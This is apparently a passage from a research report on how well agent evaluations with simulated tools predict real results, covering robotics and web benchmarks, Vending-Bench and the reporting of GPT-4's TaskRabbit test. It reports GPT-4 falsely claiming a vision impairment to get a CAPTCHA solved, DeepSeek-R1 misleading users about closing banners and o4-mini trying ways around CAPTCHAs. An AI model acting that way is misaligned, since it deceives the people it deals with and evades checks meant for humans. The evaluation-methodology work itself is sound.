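The ranking therefore carries over well, but the scores do not. Subtracting the mean gap of 9.4 points from every simulated score wouldn't correct them, because it would predict about 61% for agent A, which scores 52%, and about 21% for agent E, which scores 28%. In this example, the simulated tool inflates the better agents' scores most. This could happen if the real tool had obstacles late in each task that weak agents rarely reach.

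A correlation of 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because with five agents a random order would do at least as well one time in 24. It isn't clear that A and B really change places, either. If each score comes from 100 tasks, their three-point difference on the real tool could easily be chance.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, explain why the usual correlations between simulated and real scores can mislead. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, can be low even if the ranking is perfect. It can also change sharply with small random differences when all the agents perform about equally well. Spearman's correlation doesn't account for the size of a ranking mistake, so confusing two nearly equal agents can lower it as much as confusing a good one with a bad one.

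Their alternative, the mean maximum rank violation, measures how much a wrong ranking matters. For each agent, the evaluator takes the largest difference between its real score and that of any agent the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all agents. In the example, the largest difference is 3 points each for A and B and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.2 points, or 0.012 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. Somebody who used the simulated tool to choose the best agent would pick A and lose 3 points compared with B, which would be acceptable for many purposes.

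The same methods work for a propensity evaluation if the evaluator counts the runs in which the agent showed the behaviour being tested, such as deleting a file without permission. Such behaviour is often rare, so the test will usually need far more runs.

### Evidence from robotics

Robotics has the most paired tests, probably because its researchers have long trained robots in simulation and then had to make them work in the real world. Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models both on a robot and in a simulator, using three layouts of a laboratory, five routes per layout and three attempts per route. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

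The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, partly because of the sliding along walls and partly because almost every model had a simulated success rate near 100%, which left little variation to correlate with real success. A measure that also rewarded short routes gave a correlation of 0.60. Even so, simulated and real results differed on which model was better in 9 of the 36 pairs. After Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator's settings, this fell to 5.

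Kadian and colleagues chose those settings by trying combinations of the sliding and the random error in the robot's movements, and keeping the one with the best correlation. The improved correlation of 0.844 therefore comes from the same nine models and room used for tuning, and it would probably be somewhat lower for new models. The best setting had no random error, although real robots do move imprecisely. They suspect that their model of the error didn't match the robot. If so, a simulator may predict real results better when it leaves a feature out than when it simulates that feature badly.

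Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for robots that pick up objects and open drawers. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, matched the colours of the objects and the robot's arm, and adjusted the simulated arm's controls until it followed recorded real movements. They did not try to copy the real rooms exactly. For six control programs, the average Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.924, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.056.

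Making only part of a simulation look real could be worse than making none of it look real. On the drawer tasks, the rank violation rose from 0.087 with no visual matching to 0.142 when the background and the drawer looked real but the arm did not. It fell to 0.050 when all three matched. The researchers suspect that the inconsistency disrupted the robots' behavior. This comparison covered only three control programs, so it is suggestive at best, but it is a reason to repeat the paired test after each improvement to a simulated tool.

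A simulator that predicts the result of a new experiment deserves more confidence than one adjusted to fit old results. The most persuasive result from SIMPLER is a prediction of this kind. In simulation, the program Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour and texture of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X was less so. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper and found the same difference.

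Close agreement between one simulator and reality doesn't mean another simulator will agree as well. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared results on real robots with results from a general benchmark and from simulations built to match the real tasks. The correlation with real results was −0.475 for the benchmark and 0.895 for the matched simulations. Newer matched simulators also track real results well on some tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.971 across four tasks and four training methods when the robots had learned only from robot data. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, with much more uncertainty for opening and closing things.

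These studies show that a simulator can predict real rankings well without being an exact copy. They don't show that replica websites can do the same, because real websites may use bot detection or change their layout overnight, which are problems that don't arise with a laboratory table.

### Evidence from web agents

For web agents, the closest comparison is *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious tasks on self-hosted websites, such as adding up figures from many pages. It also tests three models on 70 similar tasks written for real sites.

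| Sites | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted | 3.4% | 36.8% | 48.3% |
| Real | 5.7% | 24.3% | 31.4% |

The three models rank in the same order, but the success rates of the two stronger ones fell by about a third on the real sites. This resembles the invented example, in which the gap grew with the score. However, the real sites had different tasks, which may simply have been harder. The matching order is also weak evidence, because three models ranked at random would match one time in six, and GPT-5 led Gemini by only five tasks on the real sites.

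*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop, but it is easy to misinterpret. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, while the other four agents completed about 30%.

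WebVoyager also uses live sites, so the drop must come from differences other than simulation. The paper identifies two. WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to mark failed tasks as successful when the agent reported success. Changing the tasks and scoring can therefore produce a gap of 30 points or more with no simulated tool involved.

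Comparing scores from replica and live sites has the same problem. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, contains replicas of 11 well-known sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail, and 112 tasks for them. The replicas use fixed data and dates, have no CAPTCHAs and start with the agent logged in. These changes should make the tasks easier than on the live web, but the published scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't show whether they do.

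| Test | Sites | Scaffold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | Replicas | REAL's own baseline agent | 41.1% |
| Online-Mind2Web, tested by Xue and colleagues | Live | Claude Computer Use | 56.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web, tested by the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | Live | Browser-Use | 38.3% |

The last figure comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 12 models on Online-Mind2Web with two shared scaffolds. The replicas appear 15 points harder than the live web when compared with one live score, but 3 points easier when compared with the other. The scoring method also affects the result. People judged that Claude Computer Use had completed 56.3% of its tasks, whereas one version of an automatic judge gave 47.3% for the same runs. None of these numbers is wrong, but comparing them can't show what difference the replicas make.

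Obstacles that replicas leave out could change the ranking of models as well as their scores. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected 109 tasks from users and had pairs of agents attempt them on the open web. The models dealt differently with CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners. OpenAI's o4-mini tried a wider variety of ways around CAPTCHAs than the other models, while DeepSeek-R1, which could not see the page, consistently misled users about having closed banners. A replica without CAPTCHAs or banners would not show these differences.

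A properly paired test of replica sites seems feasible. An evaluator could run the same tasks on Airbnb and on Garg and colleagues' copy of it, choosing tasks that make sense on both and blocking the final booking request. The evaluator would have to work out correct answers for each site separately, because the replica's flats and prices are invented. The best paired evidence for simulated tools so far concerns simpler services, such as those in the StableToolBench project.

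No published study appears to have run the same agent on the same tasks with both a human-operated browser and an automated one, so the researcher's net effect on the TaskRabbit run is unknown. If an agent needs 30 commands per task and the operator takes 20 seconds to answer each one, testing 100 tasks would take only about 17 hours, or six days at three hours a day.

### Vending-Bench and Project Vend

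*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, had models run a simulated vending machine. A few months later, in Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run an office shop. People sometimes cite these two experiments as proof that agents do well in simulation and badly in reality.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of those tested | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
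| Customers | A formula based on price, season, weather and choice of products | Anthropic employees, who could haggle |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o, using information about real companies | Andon Labs staff |
| Number of runs | Five | One |
| Result | $2,217.93 on average, from a start of $500 | A loss |

Nearly everything differs between the columns, including the model. Even the office shop had simulated suppliers, and its customers were unusual because Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

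The simulated and office results may not conflict, because the simulated runs varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst one it sold nothing and ended with $476. Since unprofitable runs were common in the simulation, one loss in an office is weak evidence that the average office result would have been lower than the simulated one.

The transcripts are more informative than the totals. In the simulation, agents typically failed by losing track of the business, for example by trying to restock before an order had arrived. In the office, the agent gave customers discounts because they asked, and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. The simulated customers could not ask for a discount, because a formula decided how much they bought. An agent that gives in to persuasion could therefore have done very well in Vending-Bench, and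 more runs would not have exposed the weakness.

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson similarly says that models "behave very differently in real life compared to in simulation", as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. The second version of the company's Vending-Bench benchmark draws on real deployments and adds complications such as adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes turning the operating histories of the company's cafés, shops and radio stations into repeatable evaluations.

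That approach could eventually allow a fair comparison between a shop and a simulation of it, using the same model, instructions and tools in both. The second phase of Project Vend did not provide one. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at roughly the same time, so no one can tell from the improved results how much each change contributed.

### When the real tool is missing or unsafe

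An evaluator who can't run whole tasks on the real tool can often run the harmless parts. For example, an agent can search a real shop and fill a basket without buying anything. Blocking only the final request, as Zhang and colleagues did, lets the agent do more of the task. When people carried out all 153 tasks, the blocking software stopped that request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation.

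Success on the harmless parts of a task doesn't reliably predict success on the whole task. *WebChoreArena* checked whether agents reached the page they needed. GPT-4o did so in 56–81% of tasks, depending on the site, but completed only 2–6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page at least as often as GPT-5 on all four sites but still completed fewer tasks. The evaluator learns more by running the same partial tasks with the simulated tool and comparing the scores than by using the partial score as a forecast. A large difference shows that the simulation is wrong even about the easy parts, but a small one doesn't show whether it is right about the rest of the task.

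The final step of a task can matter a great deal. In *ClawBench*, six of the eight models often reached the last confirmation but failed to submit it. A test that stopped once the basket was full would have missed this. Testers can catch such failures by letting the agent send the final request and then blocking it, but they won't learn how the agent would have reacted to the site's reply, such as a declined card.

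When the real tool does not exist yet, the evaluator can vary the simulated tool and see how much the score changes. Suppose an operator simulates an unfinished browser. In one set of runs, they accept commands with small mistakes, and in another, they return an error for such commands. If the agent completes 58% of tasks in the first set and 55% in the second, how the browser handles small mistakes hardly matters. If it completes 58% and 35%, the result depends on a decision the browser's developers haven't made yet, and the evaluator should report both figures.

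Several benchmarks already make such changes easy. *REAL* has settings for slow responses and errors. *WebPageBench* (2026) can swap one control for another, such as a pop-up calendar for a plain date field, without changing the task or the condition for success. Liu and colleagues recommend varying how often tools time out and sometimes returning incomplete data. It is best to change one feature at a time, because otherwise testers can't tell which one the agent is sensitive to.

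The range of scores includes the real tool's score only if the variations cover what the real tool does. For example, making the browser stricter about commands doesn't test the effect of CAPTCHAs. The average score across the variations isn't a forecast of the real score either. When Li, Hsu and colleagues averaged results over many randomly altered scenes, the correlation with real results was 0.778, compared with 0.924 when they matched the scene to the real one.

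The remaining option is to repeat the evaluation once the real tool is available. This works only if the evaluator keeps the tasks, prompts, scaffold and simulated tool, and if the model is still available. Tasks on live sites go out of date quickly. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset published in 2023, 47% were impossible or had outdated solutions. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, so that a later evaluator can tell whether the agent is wrong or the site has changed.

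The later evaluation should also repeat the runs with the simulated tool. If the company has updated the model in the meantime, comparing old simulated scores with new real ones would confuse the effect of the tool with the effect of the update. Writing down the expected gap and ranking beforehand also helps, since almost any result can seem expected once it is known.

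## How to state and report what a simulated-tool result supports

Evaluators often know that their simulated tool differs from the real one but not by how much. They can still make a careful claim if they know the direction of the error. If an agent fails to book a room through a simulated browser that accepts almost any command, it would probably fail with a stricter real browser too. If it succeeds, that may be partly because the simulated browser is lenient. When the simulated browser is stricter than the real one, success is stronger evidence than failure.

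### The direction of the error

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent can do a certain task with the real tool. A forgiving stand-in passes 95% of the agents that can do it and 40% of those that can't. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the probability to

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.50

and a failure lowers it to

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.03

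A strict stand-in might pass 60% of the able agents and 5% of the others. The same calculation then gives very different results.

| Stand-in | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiving | 50% | 3% |
| Strict | 84% | 15% |

An agent's failure with a lenient simulated browser is strong evidence that it can't do the task on the live website, while a success is only weak evidence that it can. The conclusion also depends on the evaluator's starting probability. If the evaluator had started at 80%, perhaps because the agent had done similar tasks on live websites, a failure with the lenient browser would still leave a 25% chance that the agent can do this one.

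Repeating the test may add little evidence, because an operator who accepts a vague command once will probably accept it every time. If the runs were independent, three successes with the forgiving stand-in would raise the probability from 30% to about 85%. If the same leniency lets the agent succeed in all three runs, the second and third add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 50%.

Running the task with both stand-ins is more useful. An agent that passes both can very probably do the task, and one that fails both very probably can't. If it passes with the forgiving one and fails with the strict one, the probability that it can do the task returns to exactly 30% with these numbers, assuming the two results are independent given the agent's ability. The evaluator has then learned only that the agent's ability with the real tool may depend on how strict that tool is.

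The pass rates in this example are invented, but a paired test can supply real ones. In the earlier example of 100 paired tasks, the agent succeeded with the simulated tool on 40 of the 46 tasks it completed with the real tool and on 18 of the 54 it failed. That gives estimated pass rates of 87% for tasks the agent can do and 33% for tasks it can't, so the simulated tool is forgiving. These estimates are rough, partly because one run with the real tool doesn't establish whether an agent can do a task.

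Without a paired test, evaluators can at least list the known differences between the simulated and real tools and mark each one as likely to help or hinder the agent. This works less well for a propensity evaluation, where a lifelike detail may make the agent behave better or worse, so evaluators should explain which they expect and why.

### Failing even with help

Kinniment and colleagues used the direction of a possible error to defend the main conclusion of their 2023 study of four agents. While developing their scaffold, they had tried it on some of the tasks they later scored, so the scores might have been too high. They argued that this did not affect the conclusion, because the agents completed few of the tasks even with the possible advantage. They accepted that the overlap would make any examples of competent behaviour less informative.

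Their argument concerns a scaffold, but it applies equally to a lenient operator. It also needs a second step, linking the tasks to the ability they were meant to reveal. Kinniment and colleagues were fairly confident that an agent able to survive and spread in messy real conditions could do most or all of the 12 tasks, so failing most of them counts as evidence that an agent lacks that ability.

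The argument fails if the same setup also holds the agent back, and the study's browser may have both helped and hindered the agents. The team had improved it while working on four tasks: listing the BBC's most-read articles, buying a domain name, buying something from Amazon and logging in to Gmail. The BBC task was also one of the scored tasks, so the agents may have had an advantage there. But the team was confident that the browser could be much better, and warned that the results were not an upper limit on what agents could do on the web. Of the 39 runs that agents did not fully complete, six have short descriptions that mention browsing, and in four of those six the agent got stuck in a loop. A better browser might have helped some of these runs succeed.

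In the Bayesian example, suppose the stand-in is lenient about commands but so unreliable that it passes only 60% of able agents, but also 40% of the others. If the probability that an agent is able starts at 30%, a success raises it to 39% and a failure lowers it to 22%, so neither result supports a strong claim.

The sampling may also have held the agents back. Each agent tried each task once, with the model's randomness set to zero. For one agent, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop, and Kinniment and colleagues thought small changes to the randomness or the scaffold might affect such loops. An agent that failed this way might have succeeded on a second attempt with slightly different settings.

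Even so, the conclusion seems sound for these four agents, because many of their failures had nothing to do with the browser. One agent invented a dataset, one researched the wrong person and one wrongly decided that its login details were invalid. Kinniment and colleagues also limited the claim to the agents they had built and said that the results put no upper limit on the risk from a model. Citing the study as proof that GPT-4 could not do these tasks with better tools would overstate their claim.

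The argument also fails when somebody compares agents over time. Suppose last year's agent completed nine tasks with help and this year's completes nine without any. Their scores are equal, although last year's agent might have managed only five alone. An overestimate that was harmless in last year's study would hide the improvement in this year's.

### The system card and the later account

The TaskRabbit run shows that readers can understand a result differently when they don't learn that a tool was simulated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* presented the run in a few bullet points as an example of a task. ARC Evals' later account gives a different impression, although it barely contradicts the System Card.

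| | OpenAI's system card | ARC Evals' later account |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the website | "The model messages a TaskRabbit worker" | A researcher carried out the model's browser commands |
| Task | To get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA | To hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service |
| Idea of going back to the worker for help | No information | The researcher's |
| Idea of claiming a vision impairment | The model's | The model's |
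| Ending | "The human then provides the results" | The answer expired, and the researcher ended the run |

Nearly every line in the card is true on a generous reading. For example, the worker did provide results. But a reader would naturally assume that the model used the website by itself and that the answer worked. A footnote strengthens the first assumption by describing a program that let GPT-4 execute code, reason in steps and delegate to copies of itself, without mentioning a person operating a browser.

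OpenAI included several caveats, all of them reasons the tests might have underestimated GPT-4. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and had no access to the final version, which had improvements that might help with some of the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI left out of the card the operator's leniency and the hint, which might have made the model look more capable. A company writing about risk has good reason to worry more about underestimates, but readers need both kinds of caveat to work out the direction of the error.

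In the same passage as the example, the card gave OpenAI's more cautious overall conclusion that the tested versions were ineffective at acquiring resources and replicating on their own. Most people who retold the story left this conclusion out.

ARC Evals disclosed far more. The published transcript marks the researcher's text in separate colours, so readers can see which line of reasoning a person wrote. But ARC Evals withheld the scaffold's exact syntax. This may have been a sensible precaution in 2023, but it makes it harder to judge how forgiving the researcher was about syntax.

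### How the story spread

The first journalists to cover the experiment had only the card to work from. Cox, writing for Vice, introduced the experiment by quoting the card's first bullet point. A news report that somebody reposted on a forum as *The robot apocalypse is nigh* was more cautious. It warned that there were few details about the experiment and that it was unclear whether human researchers had helped.

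Some retellings understated the model's responsibility for its actions. The news site Futurism reported that the testers had prompted the model not to reveal that it was a robot and to make up an excuse. Futurism seems to have misread the card, which quotes these sentences as the model's reasoning after a prompt to think out loud. The transcript also shows them as the model's own words.

Other accounts left out the operator. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* page lists the worker as harmed by the incident, and its summary describes GPT-4 contacting the worker and posing as a visually impaired person. ISPR's *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024), published a year and a half after the system card, says GPT-4 went on TaskRabbit and contacted a worker. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the episode in his book *Nexus*. Konch's *Review of "Nexus"* (2025) summarises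 it as GPT-4 deceiving a human "to bypass a CAPTCHA". The exchange was meant to achieve this, but the agent never got past the CAPTCHA.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was an early critic of the popular version. A later blog post, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, notes that few people are likely to have read the testers' documentation. The post argues that GPT-4 had already completed its task, which was to get a person to open an account and share the login details, before the worker asked whether it was a robot. According to the post, a fair researcher would have stopped there, but the researcher pushed the model back to the worker, and it lied only after that.

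This is a good reason not to describe the lie as part of a plan that GPT-4 devised itself. It is a weaker reason to call the test unfair, because the agent decided to check whether the new account worked, which led it to the next CAPTCHA, and the hint did not suggest lying. A person's help in bringing about the conversation matters little to whether the model would deceive somebody in it, but a great deal to whether the model would have reached it alone.

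Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) raises a different objection, that expecting the model to move on to grander schemes depends on mistaking an imitated action for a real one. It accepts that the imitation can have the same consequences, since a person solved the CAPTCHA either way. The first comment below the post repeats the popular version of the story, in which a bot gets a human to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be blind.

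ARC Evals said it wanted to explore abilities just out of reach, which is a reasonable defence of the hint. A team that wants early warning of a dangerous ability may learn more by helping an agent past one obstacle than by stopping there. But that aim doesn't justify leaving the help out of the system card, because readers couldn't tell that the run was exploratory.

The shorter version spread despite ARC Evals' fuller account. Journalists and later writers tend to repeat the most quotable lines, so those lines should include the most important caveat. If OpenAI had begun its first bullet point with "With a researcher operating the browser", Cox's quotation would have mentioned the researcher.

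### What robot studies left out

Researchers who study how people interact with robots have had similar problems with reporting. They often have a hidden person control part of a robot, such as its speech. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 such experiments published from 2001 to 2011.

| What Riek looked for | Share of the 54 experiments |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the operator could make the robot say or do | 90.7% |
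| Limits on what the operator could recognise in the participant's behaviour | 11% |
| Training of the operator before the experiment | 5.4% |
| Measurement of the operator's errors | 3.7% |

The difference between the first two rows matters especially for AI agents. An experimenter can limit the robot's output by giving the operator a fixed list of phrases, but an operator who understands everything the participant says can still choose a better phrase than the robot's software would. Similarly, an operator in an agent evaluation might return only properly formatted pages but work out what every badly written command means. The agent's observations would look authentic, even though the simulated tool accepted commands that the real one would reject.

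Only two of the 54 papers in Riek's review, which is now more than a decade old, report measuring the operator's errors. Readers of the other 52 can't tell whether those errors affected the results. The figures don't prove that the experiments were careless, because some researchers may have trained their operators without mentioning it.

Pettersson and Wik reproduce a set of questions that Riek proposed for future papers. The questions cover how many operators took part, who they were, how much training they had and whether they knew the experiment's hypothesis. They also cover how the experimenter controlled what the operator could recognise and produce, and handled deliberate and accidental errors. Other questions cover which parts of the robot worked automatically, whether participants found the simulation convincing and whether the paper discusses the method's limitations.

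*The Oz of Wizard*, by Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, discusses the reverse kind of study, in which researchers simulate the human to evaluate a robot's behaviour. This is closer to an agent evaluation, because the machine is the subject and its surroundings are simulated. The paper distinguishes rigorous models of people from simplified placeholders that only let the experiment run. Simulated tools differ in the same way. One whose responses match the real service's on a replay test can support a stronger claim than a quickly written placeholder, so readers need to know which kind was used.

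### What to disclose

Reports on AI agents vary in how much they disclose. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra states that language models simulated all the tools in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, and it gives the number of runs. Anthropic published no instructions for the staff who played the wholesaler in Project Vend.

Kinniment and colleagues' study is still a good model in several ways. They described the types of intervention, printed examples of edited refusals and part of the guidance for staff, and linked to transcripts in which coloured borders mark human edits. If they had reported the share of refusals for every run, as they did for the email run, the agents would have been easier to compare.

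Adapting Riek's questions to agent evaluations gives a list like this:

- which tools were real, and who or what simulated the others, including the version of any language model;
- what the operator or simulating model could see, such as the task, the agent's reasoning or the result that the team expected;
- which commands the simulated tool accepted, what it did with unclear ones, and how it chose its errors and delays;
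- how many operators took part, how much training they had, and how often they made mistakes or disagreed;
- the number and type of interventions in each run, with the exact text that people added or changed;
- how every run ended, including any that the team stopped, repeated or discarded;
- whether the agent showed signs of recognising the simulation;
- the known differences from the real tool, whether each probably helped or hindered the agent, and the result of any direct comparison.

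Most of this can go in an appendix, but the summary needs to include who operated the tool, whether anybody helped the agent and how the run ended. Those three facts would have prevented most of the confusion about the TaskRabbit case without helping anyone build a dangerous agent.

Publishing the full transcripts is valuable but doesn't replace the list. Few readers will read a whole transcript, and even those who do can't tell whether the operator had read the scoring rules or whether the team discarded earlier runs.

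### A claim rewritten

A typical weak claim is "GPT-4 tricked a human into solving a CAPTCHA so that it could get into a website." It leaves out the researcher, implies that the plan worked and gives no hint that it describes a single run. An accurate version is longer:

In one test before GPT-4's release, a researcher carried out the model's browser commands and, when it got stuck, prompted it to ask a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker sent an answer, but it expired before the model could use it. The run shows that the model could tell such a lie in this situation, but not how often it would, or whether it would have got that far with an automated browser.

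For a headline, "GPT-4 lied to a worker in a test with a researcher at the browser" is short enough and still true.
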